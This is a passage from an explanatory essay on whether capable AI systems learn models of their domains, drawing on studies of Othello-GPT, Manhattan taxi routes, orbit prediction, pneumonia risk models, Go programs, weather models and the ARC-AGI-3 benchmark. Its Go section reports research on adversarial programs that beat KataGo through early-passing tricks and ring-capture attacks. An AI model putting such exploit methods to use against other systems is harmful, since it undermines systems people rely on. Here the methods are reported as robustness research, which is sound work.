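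The proof doesn't rule out a table that lists the right action for every goal and every history, so a machine like Block's, with its stored conversations, could also satisfy the theorem. But the table would be impossibly large. With 20 states and 5 actions, there are 100 state-action pairs, and any set of them can be a goal. That makes about 10³⁰ possible goals before we combine any of them into sequences.

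A smaller table could hold only the answers to the investigator's questions, since the proof needs only about n goals for each probability. But that table would list, for each door, the value of k at which to switch from right to left. Dividing those values by the number of visits gives the probabilities. The table would be a world model in a different notation, so this version of the objection doesn't seem to weaken the theorem.

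Brooks might also accept the theorem and keep designing robots as he did, because it doesn't show that engineers should build a model into an agent. Richens and colleagues think it removes one reason for avoiding explicit models, namely that accurate models are hard to learn. If every general agent has to learn one anyway, leaving it out of the design doesn't save the effort. But an engineer could still train a network just to act well and let the model form inside it. The theorem does contradict the idea that such an agent could become general without learning how its environment works.

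By the same reasoning, if no human or machine can learn an accurate model of a domain, no agent can be reliably good at a wide range of long tasks there. Richens and colleagues expect that agents in such domains will have to keep learning as they act, and that the domain will limit how fast they can learn.

### Specialists fall outside the theorem

The theorem requires an agent to be good at many goals, but many effective systems have only one. For example, a chess program's only goal may be to reach a winning position eventually. By the theorem's definition, that goal has a depth of 1, even if the game takes 80 moves, because it has no sub-goals that must be reached first. The main theorem sets no useful limit at that depth, and the second theorem covers only goals for the next step. So it seems we can't use either theorem to determine whether a chess program must contain a model of chess.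 It may well contain one, but we would need other evidence to show that it does.

Richens and colleagues don't discuss investing, but an index fund seems to fall outside their theorem for the same reason. Its one fixed goal is to match its index. It would buy the same shares whether the market was likely to rise by 10% next year or to fall by half, so nobody could recover those probabilities from its behavior. The fund fails the theorem's test of competence, so it isn't a counterexample. Suppose a client asked it either to double her money within ten years or to avoid any year with a loss of more than 10%, whichever was more likely to succeed. The fund would still buy the same shares. An adviser who could choose well between such goals, for every client and over many years, would have to know a great deal about how the market behaves.

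## Do capable AI systems contain models of their domains?

The theorems about general agents don't show whether a neural network that has only learned to continue lists of moves or directions contains a model of its domain. To find out, researchers have to examine the network. They have mostly studied small networks in domains where they already know the right model, such as a board game, a street map or the motion of planets. Some of these networks contain a good model and use it. Others do the task they were trained on just as well with a poor model, and tend to fail when the task changes.

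### Two ways to look for a model

A neural network turns each input into lists of numbers, called activations, which it passes from layer to layer. A probe is a small program that learns to predict a fact about the domain from these numbers, such as whether a certain square on a game board is empty. If the probe predicts accurately on inputs it wasn't trained on, the activations carry that information.

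Even if a probe finds information in a network's activations, the network might not use it. *The Philosophy of Language Models* (Millière and Buckner, 2026) illustrates this with grammar. To continue "The keys to the cabinet", a language model should write "are" rather than "is". A probe might show that its activations encode a plural subject. To test whether the model relies on this information, researchers can intervene by erasing it and checking whether the model starts to get the verb wrong. Millière and Buckner think an activation pattern must at least pass both tests before we can say that it represents something.

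The other approach is to infer a model from outputs alone, as the investigator did with the robot and the stiff door. It works on commercial systems whose makers keep the internals private, and researchers don't have to guess how the network might encode a fact. But a network can give a wrong answer either because it has no good model or because it has one and failed to use it, and researchers may not be able to tell which from outputs alone.

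Both approaches require researchers to choose in advance which model to look for, so a network that relied on a correct theory unknown to them could fail every test.

### Othello-GPT

In Othello, two players take turns placing discs on a board of 64 squares. Each move must trap a line of the opponent's discs between the new disc and another of the player's own, and the trapped discs change colour. One move can alter many squares, and the legal moves depend on the whole position.

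In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a small GPT-type network on 20 million Othello games made up of random legal moves. The network received only lists of moves, with each square as an arbitrary symbol, so it was never told that there was a board or which squares were next to each other. Its task was to predict a legal next move, not to win. After training, its first choice was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 93% before training.

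The network hadn't simply memorised games. The researchers picked one of the four possible opening moves and trained another copy without any games that began with it. This removed a quarter of all possible games, but the copy's error rate was still only 0.02%.

They then trained probes to read from the activations whether each square was empty, black or white. A simple probe, which takes a weighted sum of the activations, was wrong more than 20% of the time. A more flexible one was wrong only 1.7% of the time in the best layer. On an untrained network, the same kind of flexible probe was wrong about 26% of the time, so the trained network must have computed most of the information about the board, rather than the probe working it out from traces of the moves.

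To intervene, the researchers altered the activations until the probe's output changed for one square, then let the network continue its computation. If the network used its record of the board, it should now predict moves that were legal on the altered board. In 1,000 tests it made an average of 0.12 errors per position, counting both illegal moves it predicted and legal moves it missed. A network unaffected by the change would have averaged 2.68. In another 1,000 tests, the altered board was one that no legal game can reach, and the network averaged 0.06 errors, compared with 2.59 for an unaffected network.

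The second set of tests is more impressive because it used positions that never occur in a game. A store of past games can't contain such positions, so the network needed some general way to get from a position to its legal moves. In effect, it correctly predicted which moves would be legal if the board were different.

*Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg, 2023) found that a simple probe could read the board from the same network after all. The network records whether a disc belongs to the player about to move or to the opponent, whereas the earlier probes had looked for black and white discs. A black disc belongs to the mover on one turn and to the opponent on the next, so a simple probe for "black" doesn't work. A probe may therefore fail just because the researchers were looking for the wrong variable.

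### Taxi routes through Manhattan

Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, asked whether a network could learn a city's street map from directions alone. They took the start and end points of real taxi rides in Manhattan and generated routes on a map of 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. They wrote each route as a start, a destination and a list of turns such as "north, north-east, east". They trained one network on the shortest routes, another on routes that were shortest after they randomly changed the streets' lengths to imitate traffic, and a third on random walks.

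The networks gave legal routes 96% to 99% of the time on new pairs of starting points and destinations. The first network found the shortest route 97% of the time. A company selling directions might have considered these results good enough and stopped testing.

But making legal moves can be weak evidence that a system has a model of the game. Vafa and colleagues give the example of a game in which players drop discs into seven columns, each 1,000 discs high, until the board is full. A program that picks columns at random, without tracking the board, makes a legal move more than 99% of the time, because the columns fill up only near the end.

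The researchers therefore looked at longer continuations. If two routes lead to the same intersection and have the same destination, any continuation that is legal after one is legal after the other. A network that tracks its position on a map should accept the same continuations after both. The researchers' "compression" score measures how well it does this, with 1 as a perfect score. They also tested detours by replacing some of the network's turns with other legal turns chosen at random and having it continue from there.

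| Network trained on | Legal routes, no detours | 1% of turns replaced | 10% replaced | 75% replaced | Compression score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest routes | 99% | 69% | 8% | 0% | 0.10 |
| Shortest routes with altered street lengths | 96% | 52% | 3% | 0% | 0.05 |
| Random walks | 99% | 99% | 100% | 74% | 0.50 |

The first two networks almost always failed when one turn in ten was wrong. A human driver with a map would have little trouble with such detours. The third network did well, perhaps because the random walks it was trained on are also full of pointless turns. But it was trained on 91 million routes, compared with 2.9 million in the shortest-route data, so we can't attribute its success to the type of route alone.

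Even so, Vafa and colleagues concluded that this third network was very far from having the true map. They had it generate 6,400 routes and drew the simplest map that would make its directions possible. On that map, some streets ran east though the network had labelled them north-west, and others would have to pass over other streets. To check whether this could be explained by occasional errors from a network with an accurate map, they added random errors to correct routes at the same rate as the network's own. The map they drew from those routes was much closer to Manhattan's real streets.

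The contrast was similar in Othello. The network that Li and colleagues had trained on random games passed these tests and kept playing almost perfectly when the researchers forced unusual moves on it, but the one they had trained on about 112,000 championship games failed at once.

### Inside the taxi network

Two years later, in *World Modeling in Transformers*, Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026) examined the inside of the network that had learned from random walks and found a highly accurate map of Manhattan.

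They first averaged the network's activations for each intersection. They could then tell where the network was on a new ride by comparing its activations with these averages. This worked at least 90% of the time for 99.6% of the intersections.

The researchers then tested whether the network used these patterns. Suppose the destination is one move north of one intersection and one move east of another. A taxi should go north from the first and east from the second. With the taxi at the first intersection, they subtracted that intersection's pattern from the network's activations and added the pattern for the second. If the network relies on these patterns, it should now go east. In 200 such tests, it made the right move for the second intersection 93% of the time. It never did so without the change, and it did so 8% of the time with the pattern of a random intersection.

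The network also encodes which streets connect the intersections. The researchers inserted the pattern for one intersection, gave the network a legal move, and checked which intersection's pattern grew most. The correct next intersection ranked first for 77% of streets and in the top five for 93%.

A separate part of the activations works as a compass that points to the destination. When Beckmann and colleagues set the compass to north, the taxi drove north. When they removed it, the taxi still made legal turns but rarely reached distant destinations, so the network's knowledge of the streets is separate from its ability to tell which way to go.

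Beckmann and colleagues think the network's directions implied impossible streets, despite its good map, because of how the map is stored. Each of about 4,500 intersections has its own pattern, but most of the variation between the patterns fits into 244 dimensions, so they overlap. When the pattern for the taxi's true intersection is active, others are partly active too. The true pattern is normally much stronger, but on long rides that are still far from the destination, it weakens and the interference grows. Sometimes the pattern for a wrong intersection becomes the strongest, and the network makes a turn that is legal there but not where the taxi is.

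Such rides were rare in training. The typical training ride began 9 moves from its destination, while the rides used to reconstruct the map typically began 32 moves away. Vafa and colleagues' check with random errors doesn't rule out this explanation, because a model that confuses one street corner with another doesn't make random errors.

To test their explanation, Beckmann and colleagues strengthened the pattern for the true intersection after every move. This raised the share of long rides with only legal turns from 91.5% to 97.3%, removing about two-thirds of the failures. Success on a hard version of the detour test rose only from 63% to 72%, and the compression score from 0.52 to 0.69. So getting lost explains much of the network's trouble, but not all. The researchers also had to supply the correct position, and even an accurate map is of little use to a network that doesn't know where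 it is on the map.

The two networks trained on shortest routes had a working compass, but the researchers could reliably read only 13% of intersections in the first and 17% in the second. An earlier probe by Vafa and colleagues had found the right intersection about nine times in ten in these networks, so the size of the gap depends on the method. But the streets were also hard to find. A probe identified the next intersection for 24% of moves in the first network and 12% in the second, compared with 89% in the network trained on random walks.

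This is the most informative result on whether effectiveness requires a model. The network that gave the most useful directions, nearly always by the shortest route, had one of the worst maps. It seems to have relied on a sense of direction and a partial knowledge of the streets, which was enough as long as it didn't have to leave the usual route.

### One model or many rules of thumb?

One reading of these experiments is that a capable network contains a coherent model of its domain. The interventions on Othello-GPT and the taxi network are the best evidence for this, because changing one internal variable changed the network's moves just as changing the real board or the taxi's real position would have.

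Another reading is that Othello-GPT has learned a large collection of local heuristics, or rules of thumb. Millière and Buckner report that, in later work, the network seems to combine many such rules, some of which conflict, and that researchers found no single, compact procedure for working out the board. One such rule might be that if a player has just played in a certain corner and the next two squares are occupied, those two discs probably belong to that player. Each rule covers a few situations, and together they are nearly always right. One might expect this from training, which strengthens anything that improves the next prediction, whether or not it is consistent with the other rules.

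A third possibility is a partial model, which is accurate about the features of the domain that matter for the task and vague about others. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, found support for this with a method they call an inductive bias probe. They assigned each Othello position a 0 or a 1 at random, trained a network further on a small number of examples, and looked at how it extended the pattern to others. Two scores summarise the result:

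- respecting the state: the chance that two games that lead to the same position get the same answer
- distinguishing states: the chance that two games that lead to different positions get different answers

We need both scores because a network that always answered 0 would score perfectly on the first and zero on the second. The networks' answers depended only weakly on the board. They tended to treat two positions alike if the same next moves were legal in both, even when the discs were arranged differently.

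Grouping situations by their legal moves is not good evidence that a network lacks a model and has learned little beyond what it needs for the next move. Beckmann and colleagues found the same grouping in the taxi network, alongside a faithful map. Intersections with the same legal exits had similar patterns. They argue that this makes the network more reliable, because if it mistakes one such intersection for another, its next turn will still be legal.

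More attempts to repair networks' mistakes would make it easier to choose between the readings. If a network has a coherent model but has the wrong position in it, correcting one variable should remove many different errors at once, as it did for the taxi network on long rides, whereas if it has only separate rules, each error needs its own repair. Testing networks on unfamiliar cases also helps. A network with a good model should fail on them rarely and for reasons we can identify, while one with many local rules should fail in different ways in different parts of the domain.

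The readings are also less opposed than they sound, because what a network represents is separate from how it computes that representation. Othello-GPT could use hundreds of clumsy rules to produce an accurate record of the board, and then use that record to choose its moves. On the evidence so far, "partial model" seems the best description of what most of these networks have, with the taxi network trained on random walks closest to having a complete one. Partial models are close to the fractured understanding that Freeborn expects.

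Some researchers set a higher standard and ask whether a system can use its model to try out actions in advance. *Agentic World Modeling* (Chu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of more than 400 works, distinguishes a predictor, which is good at predicting the next step, from a simulator, which can compare several possible futures and check that each obeys the rules of the domain. Millière and Buckner say there is no evidence that Othello-GPT simulates future moves. Its record of the board guides its next move, as a learned policy would.

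### From small networks to language models

The largest network in these experiments had 1.5 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. Each network learned a single domain from scratch. Frontier systems are far larger, learn from text about almost everything, and then receive further training on conversation and problem-solving. A finding that a taxi network has or lacks a model of its domain may therefore not apply to them.

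Some of the tests have worked on larger models. *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (Yuan and Søgaard, 2025) trained seven language models on Othello moves, including LLaMA-2, Mistral and Qwen2.5, and recovered the layout of the board with up to 99% accuracy. The models had also learned similar features of the board. This suggests the original result wasn't a quirk of one small network. The experiment doesn't show what these models had already learned from text.

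In their study of taxi routes, Vafa and colleagues also tested ordinary language models on puzzles about three people in three seats. Suppose one set of clues puts Ann in seat 1 and Bob in seat 2, and another puts Bob in seat 2 and Carol in seat 3. Both sets leave the same single arrangement, so the same further statements are consistent with each. The compression score measures how often a model treats such sets as equivalent. GPT-4 solved every puzzle when the clues fixed the seating completely, but its compression score was only 0.21. The best score among eight models was 0.53. These models date from 2023 and 2024, and the seating puzzles are a narrow test, so we can infer little about later systems from the scores.

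Interventions have also worked on a commercial language model, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic asked it for the capital of the state that contains Dallas. The model activated a pattern for Texas before answering Austin. When the researchers replaced that pattern with the one for California, the model answered Sacramento. It had therefore reached Austin in two steps, finding the state and then its capital, rather than recalling a stored sentence.

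The same study found something closer to rules of thumb in arithmetic. To add 36 and 59, the model used one path to estimate the rough size of the total, about 92, and another to work out the last digit, 5. Together these gave 95. The model used neither the method that schools teach nor a table of stored sums.

Language models can also have the right internal structure and not use it, like the student who misapplies Newton's law. The argument that all birds can fly, penguins are birds, and so penguins can fly is logically valid, but its conclusion is false. Millière and Buckner describe evidence that language models can develop a general mechanism for judging arguments of this form, and that their knowledge of the world can override it when the two conflict. In a 2026 study that Beckmann and colleagues cite, Michael Lepori and colleagues found that language models can build a representation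 from the text they are given and still fail to use it when a task requires it.

None of this evidence comes from the leading systems of late 2026. No published study seems to have checked such a system's model of a whole domain as thoroughly as Beckmann and colleagues checked the taxi network. The theorem about general agents gives some reason to expect predictive models in such systems, but it doesn't show whether those models will explain anything.

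### Orbits without gravity

The clearest evidence on that point comes from an experiment on simulated planetary motion. In the same 2025 study that introduced the inductive bias probe, Vafa and colleagues simulated many solar systems with Newton's laws and recorded the planets' positions at regular intervals. They trained a network to predict each planet's next position, which it did very accurately, even for solar systems it hadn't seen.

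They then asked whether the network had learned anything like Newton's law of gravitation,

F = Gm₁m₂/r²

where F is the force between two bodies, m₁ and m₂ are their masses, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. Doubling the distance cuts the force to a quarter, in any solar system. The researchers trained the network further on a small number of examples in which the right answer was the force on a planet at each point of its orbit. If the network's predictions already depended on something like force, a few examples should have been enough for it to fill in the rest.

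The network predicted forces poorly. The researchers used a program that searches for a formula to fit a set of numbers, and the formulas it found for the network's predictions did not resemble Newton's law. The formulas also differed from one sample of solar systems to another. The researchers conclude that the network had learned piecemeal heuristics rather than one law.

This test shows how the network adapts to a new task, but a network might encode forces in a form that a little extra training doesn't bring out. The network also had little need to learn about forces, because the simulation left out the planets' pull on one another. Every orbit was therefore an ellipse, and a network could predict a planet's path by fitting an ellipse to its positions so far, much as Kepler did without a theory of gravity.

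More data doesn't seem to help. *From Kepler to Newton* (2026), a reply to this study, points out that the network failed to learn forces even with 20 billion tokens (units of input) of training data. The paper attributes the failure to the network's design. The original network treated positions as separate symbols, so two neighbouring points in space could look unrelated. When the network predicted positions as numbers instead, and training made it robust to small errors, it learned to fit ellipses. To learn forces, it also had to be limited to the last few positions. A network with that limit can't fit an ellipse to a long record, so it has to work out how the planet's motion is changing at that moment, which requires something like a force.

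So a network of this kind can learn the explanatory model, but it can also predict accurately without learning it. Whether the missing explanation matters depends on what the network is used for. MIT's *Can large language models figure out the real world?* (2025) notes that Newton's laws also apply to the path of a cannonball and the Moon's pull on the tides. The first network could continue an orbit very accurately, but it had learned nothing that would help with cannonballs or tides.

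## What goes wrong when a system is competent without understanding?

The network that predicted orbits without learning about forces did no harm, because nobody planned to steer anything with it. Researchers have found similar gaps in understanding in systems intended for use in hospitals, weather services and other places. The gaps didn't show up in these systems' excellent test scores, because the test cases resembled the training cases.

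### Asthma and the risk of dying

In the mid-1990s, a large American project tried to predict which patients with pneumonia were likely to die, so that doctors could admit those at high risk and treat the others at home. Home treatment is cheaper, and also safer for people who aren't very ill. According to *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015), the most accurate programs were neural networks. On one set of patients they had an AUC of 0.86, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression, a standard statistical method. AUC is the chance that a program gives a higher risk to a random patient who died than to a random survivor, so guessing scores 0.5.

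Another program in the project was less accurate but produced rules that people could read. One rule was that asthma lowers a pneumonia patient's risk of dying. Asthma actually makes pneumonia much more dangerous, but the rule accurately summarized the records. Hospitals usually sent asthma patients with pneumonia straight to intensive care, and the treatment worked so well that they died less often than other patients.

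Suppose hospitals send all asthma patients to intensive care, where 5% die, and 25% would die at home. A program that learns from the records will predict a 5% risk. That prediction will stay accurate as long as hospitals keep treating these patients the same way, so testing it on more records will only confirm it. But the project wanted to use the predictions to choose the treatment. If doctors sent home everyone with a predicted risk of 5%, they would make the prediction wrong, because 25% of the asthma patients would die.

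The program could predict how many asthma patients die, but not how many would die if doctors treated them differently. This limit doesn't always matter. In *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models*, Caruana (2022) calls a later version good for health insurers, who need to know what will happen to patients under ordinary care. That version needed repair only if doctors were going to use it to decide on treatment.

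No patients were harmed, because the project chose not to try the neural networks on them. The researchers assumed that the networks had also learned the asthma rule. They knew several ways to remove it, but they couldn't tell what else the networks had learned. For example, if pregnant women with pneumonia also got unusually intensive treatment, a network might recommend sending them home. The project instead used logistic regression, which had learned the same rule, but only as a single number that anyone could change.

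In 2015, Caruana and colleagues applied a newer kind of model to the records of 14,199 of these patients. The model adds up a separate contribution from each fact about the patient and from a few pairs of facts. Its AUC was 0.857, slightly better than logistic regression (0.843) and some methods that are much harder to interpret. It learned the asthma rule again, but the researchers could see the rule on a graph and delete it. The model also treated chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain as good signs, perhaps for the same reason.

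But deleting the rule only makes asthma neutral, when it should count as a danger. The right number depends on how many asthma patients would die if treated at home, and the records contain little evidence of that because few of them were treated there. More data of the same kind would not help, so someone who knows what asthma does to the lungs has to supply at least the direction of the effect.

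### Rings on a Go board

The pneumonia programs lacked information they needed. Go programs have the complete rules and can generate as many practice games as their makers' computing budget allows, so their failures are harder to blame on missing information.

In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a grid. A player captures a group of enemy stones by occupying every empty point next to it. KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program in 2022, learned by playing against itself and is far better than any human. Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained a second program solely to beat KataGo (*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, 2022).

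A game of Go ends when both players pass, and their first attacker won by getting KataGo to pass while KataGo was behind under the scoring rules it had trained on. When KataGo played without looking ahead, this worked 99.9% of the time. The researchers then wrote a rule to stop KataGo from passing too early, and the attacker lost all 1,000 games.

A new attacker found a more serious weakness. It got KataGo to build a large ring of stones around some of the attacker's own, and then captured the ring. KataGo lost 97% of 1,000 games while examining 4,096 positions per move, which makes it much stronger than the best human players. It still lost 72% of 50 games when it examined 10 million positions per move, which can take over an hour on a good home computer. KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, and the estimate often dropped sharply only one move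 before it lost the ring.

Human amateurs can beat the attacker. But one of the researchers, a Go expert, learned the trick from its games and won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot. The researcher won even after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start, an advantage with which a human professional would almost never lose. Players had studied with KataGo since 2019, but apparently none had exploited the weakness.

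KataGo uses the exact rules of Go when it looks ahead, so it predicts perfectly how each move changes the board. But it can't search to the end of most games, so it relies on a neural network to evaluate the positions it reaches, and that network misjudges rings of stones. An agent can therefore predict the immediate effect of every action correctly and still misjudge which situations are dangerous.

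### Three attempts at a repair

From December 2022, KataGo's developers started a small share of its practice games from positions with rings. A network from May 2023 was almost immune to the original attacker, which won none of 50 games even though KataGo was barely looking ahead. Wang and colleagues then trained the attacker further, and it won 47% of 400 games against the same network, even with KataGo searching 4,096 positions per move. The attacker still used rings, in a slightly different way.

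In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024), Tseng, McLean and colleagues tested this defence again after KataGo had more than twice as much practice with rings. A new attacker beat KataGo's May 2024 network in 56% of games, even when KataGo examined 65,536 positions per move. Another attacker beat a slightly older network by getting it to give away two stones for no reason, though this worked less well when KataGo looked further ahead.

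The researchers also alternately trained an attacker and a defender against each other for nine rounds. The final defender lost only a few percent of its games against the attackers it had trained on. But a new attacker, trained with less than 5% of the defender's computing power, learned another version of the ring attack and won 81% of games when the defender examined 512 positions per move.

KataGo's weakness to ring attacks may not come from its type of network. That network builds up its view of the board from small neighbourhoods, which might make it hard to detect that a long chain of stones closes on itself. Tseng and colleagues therefore trained a program of professional strength with a vision transformer, which can relate distant points directly, but it also lost to ring attacks. They now suspect that self-play is the cause, since a program that only plays copies of itself may never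 face an opponent that makes it defend a ring.

Extra practice removed only the errors it covered, and the next attacker won by changing the size of the ring or the stones inside it. People barely notice these differences, and an experienced player can easily tell a novice how to defend against every version of the attack. The Go programs therefore seem to use many separate rules of thumb to judge rings, and to lack the simple idea a beginner uses.

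The defended networks still took more computing power to beat, especially when they looked far ahead. Wang and colleagues think that much more training of this kind might make attacks on KataGo require too much computing power to be feasible. KataGo would then be safe in practice, whether or not it had learned what a ring is.

### Storms stronger than any in the data

AI weather models learn from decades of past weather, and many now forecast more accurately on average than programs based on the physics of the atmosphere. They might have learned how the atmosphere works, or they might do well because most weather resembles earlier weather. To find out, Y. Qiang Sun and colleagues (2025) trained two versions of FourCastNet, one of these models. One version learned from all the data, and the other from data without tropical cyclones of Category 3 to 5, the three strongest classes. Both forecast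 the world's weather about equally well, but the second version couldn't forecast Category 5 storms and predicted much weaker ones instead.

Two further versions were trained on strong cyclones from every ocean region except one, the North Atlantic for one version and the western Pacific for the other. Both showed some skill at forecasting Category 5 storms in the region left out. So FourCastNet had learned something general about strong cyclones that it could apply in a new place, but it couldn't infer from weaker storms how a stronger one would behave. A physics-based program uses the same equations for storms of any strength, so it doesn't need an example of each.

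*Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past* (2026), which examines whether oddities in accurate AI weather models are faults, cites two later studies of extremes. Sun and colleagues studied the 2024 storm that brought unprecedented rain to Dubai. They attributed the AI forecasts' success to heavy storms from other regions in the models' training data. Zhongwei Zhang and colleagues found that physics-based models forecast record-breaking extremes better than AI models did.

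A storm can also be unusual in its path. *AI Models Still Lag Behind Traditional Numerical Models in Predicting Sudden-Turning Typhoons* (2025) tested Pangu-Weather, a Chinese AI model, on cyclones from 2020 to 2024. The model predicted their tracks better overall than the physics-based models, but did badly on storms that turned suddenly, such as Typhoon Khanun in 2023. Such storms are too rare for these errors to show in the average.

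Newer models have improved on cyclones. *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (2026) tested three of them on 178 storms. Two beat the leading European physics-based forecasts by more near cyclones than across the world as a whole. But the strengths they predicted still resembled those in the archive they first learned from, even after further training on a more detailed source. Because that archive contains many strong cyclones, the result doesn't show that AI models can now forecast a kind of storm missing from their training data. The obvious repair for FourCastNet is to put the strong storms back into its data, which isn't possible for storms that haven't happened yet.

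### The right definition and the wrong use

KataGo plays superbly but lacks a concept that any beginner can explain. Language models sometimes have the opposite problem: they can explain a concept correctly but can't use it. In *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025) describe asking GPT-4o what an ABAB rhyme scheme is. It explained the scheme clearly and correctly, but when asked to write in it, it produced words that didn't rhyme. When asked about those words, it recognised that they didn't rhyme. The researchers call this "potemkin understanding", after the villages that were supposedly only painted fronts.

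Mancoridis and colleagues explain why exams work on people. Someone who thinks the middle line of a haiku has eight syllables, rather than seven, will get every haiku wrong in the same way, so one or two questions reveal the mistake. People misunderstand most ideas in only a few ways, and examiners choose questions that catch those misunderstandings. The researchers call a set of questions a "keystone" if only people who understand the idea can answer all of them correctly. If a language model can misunderstand an idea in ways that no person does, it might pass the keystone without understanding the idea. This makes the doubt about GPT-4's bar exam score more precise.

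The researchers tested seven models on 32 ideas from literature, game theory and psychology. The models defined the ideas correctly 94.2% of the time. After defining an idea correctly, they failed 40% of the time at producing an example that met certain conditions, and 40% of the time at editing one. When they had to judge whether an example fitted the idea, they were wrong about 28% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The paper reports this as a 55% failure rate because it doubles the errors so that guessing would score 100%.

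These failures might come from a consistent but mistaken idea, like the eight-syllable haiku, or from several conflicting ones. To distinguish the two, the researchers had each model produce an example or non-example of a concept, then judge it in a separate conversation. The models contradicted themselves about 11% of the time on average. The rate was 32% for GPT-4o and less than 2% for o3-mini, an OpenAI model trained to reason before answering.

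In a further test, the models wrote and answered questions related to ones they had already answered correctly, then graded the answers. In one case, Claude correctly answered that two people whose great-grandfathers were brothers are third cousins, but then marked this answer as wrong. The researchers added deliberately wrong answers to catch models that mark everything as correct, and found that about 31% of the grades were wrong. They consider this a minimum, since a model can also mark a mistake as correct.

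The study's main weakness is that no people took the tests. It includes examples of mistakes that somebody who understood the idea wouldn't make, but we don't know how often people would fail the same tasks after giving a correct definition. Some tasks also required judgement, such as deciding whether a Reddit post shows a certain psychological bias, so a few of the "failures" may be reasonable disagreements with the experts who labelled the posts.

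People also pass exams without understanding. Around 1990, the physicist Eric Mazur found that many of his Harvard students could calculate the currents in a complicated circuit but couldn't say what would happen to the bulbs in a simple one if somebody closed a switch. Asking for a single definition may be too easy a test of understanding. Mancoridis and colleagues tried harder tests, which required several correct judgements about examples as well as a definition, and found that models that passed them did only modestly better on the remaining questions. This is good evidence that the models' understanding was patchy. But the models date from early 2025 or before, so the failure rates may be very different for the systems of late 2026.

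### Games without instructions

The best evidence that newer systems can handle unfamiliar problems comes from a set of small video games. The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes these games, which test whether an AI can work out rules it hasn't been told. Each game has a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and at least six levels. People could solve every game, though players get no instructions and have to find out what the controls do and what counts as winning. The designers avoided words, numbers and anything that resembled an existing game.

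In March 2026, no leading AI system scored even 1%. That figure makes the systems look worse than they were, because the score depends on how many actions a player needs. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* explains the formula for each level:

score = (human actions / AI actions)²

Scores are capped at 100%. A system that takes twice as many actions as the human standard gets 25% for the level, and one that takes ten times as many gets 1%. Even allowing for this strict scoring, the systems plainly couldn't play. With software that researchers built around it for one game they knew, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on that game and 0% on an unfamiliar one.

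Six months later, the best score was more than a hundred times higher. The figures in the table come from the ARC Prize Foundation, except the 38.3%, which comes from OpenAI.

| Date in 2026 | System | Standard test | With the maker's own memory features |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 0.37% | |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | 38.3% |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |

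The standard test is the fairer comparison because it treats all systems alike. No higher score on it seems to have appeared by early October. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that on 96% of levels, Astra with its memory features used fewer actions than the median player among those who finished the level. That is a lower bar than the second-best of ten players, which The Decoder described in March.

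While playing, Astra wrote itself notes in a compact code that recorded where things were, what each control did and which steps came next. In a separate test that let it run programs, it wrote one to predict how the guards in a maze would move and another to check those predictions against what happened. This is a model of the domain that people can read, and Astra built it within a single game.

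### New games or familiar kinds of game?

Astra's makers knew what ARC-AGI-3 looked like, even if they hadn't seen the games in the official test. The foundation thinks this kind of knowledge spoiled its two earlier tests, which used puzzles on coloured grids. Google's Gemini 3 once reasoned about such a puzzle using the foundation's number for each colour, though nobody had told it the numbers. A company could generate millions of similar puzzles and train a model on them until few of the test puzzles were really new to it.

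Something similar may have happened with ARC-AGI-3. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* reports results from Witness, a private set of puzzle games by Guanghan Ning. Opus 5 improved much less over its predecessor, Opus 4.8, on these games than on ARC-AGI-3. One game used common mechanics, so Opus 5 could state its hidden rules before making a move. When another game combined its rules in a less familiar way, Opus 5 did worse than Opus 4.8. Ning thinks this fits training on games of the same type, though he can't tell what data Anthropic used. It matters more now whether Astra shows the same pattern, but these results don't cover Astra.

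The foundation says that Astra's results are a major advance but don't make it a general intelligence. Unlike hospitals and markets, the games always respond the same way to the same action, and each has a definite goal. But the foundation had expected that AI systems would still need many more actions than people to solve a game. Astra didn't, so it would be a mistake to treat the older failures as permanent limits of AI.

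### What a failure is evidence of

People fail on unfamiliar cases too. In 1973, the psychologists William Chase and Herbert Simon showed a chess master positions for five seconds each. He could put most of the pieces back from memory when the position came from a real game, but did no better than a beginner when the pieces were placed randomly. Much of his skill evidently depended on patterns from real games, but that doesn't mean he didn't understand chess.

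Failure under distribution shift is therefore weak evidence that a system lacks understanding. The theorem about agents that cope with a wide range of changes doesn't strengthen this evidence, because it shows only that such agents must have a causal model, and an agent that fails may also have one. An agent can have a good model but lose track of its position in it, as the taxi network did on long rides.

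GPT-5.6 Sol's low score on ARC-AGI-3 seems to be a case of this kind, since the model could evidently work out the rules but couldn't retain what it had worked out. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, the standard test discarded the model's reasoning after every action. With two settings that kept its reasoning and summarised older material, its score rose from 7.8% to 38.3%. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes a game in which no leading model had got past the first level on the official leaderboard. With the new settings, GPT-5.6 Sol solved all six levels.

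This is one reason Chen and colleagues recommend saying exactly which system a claim is about. A trained model on its own and the same model with memory and other tools may differ in what they understand, just as a student may be able to follow a proof only with pencil and paper.

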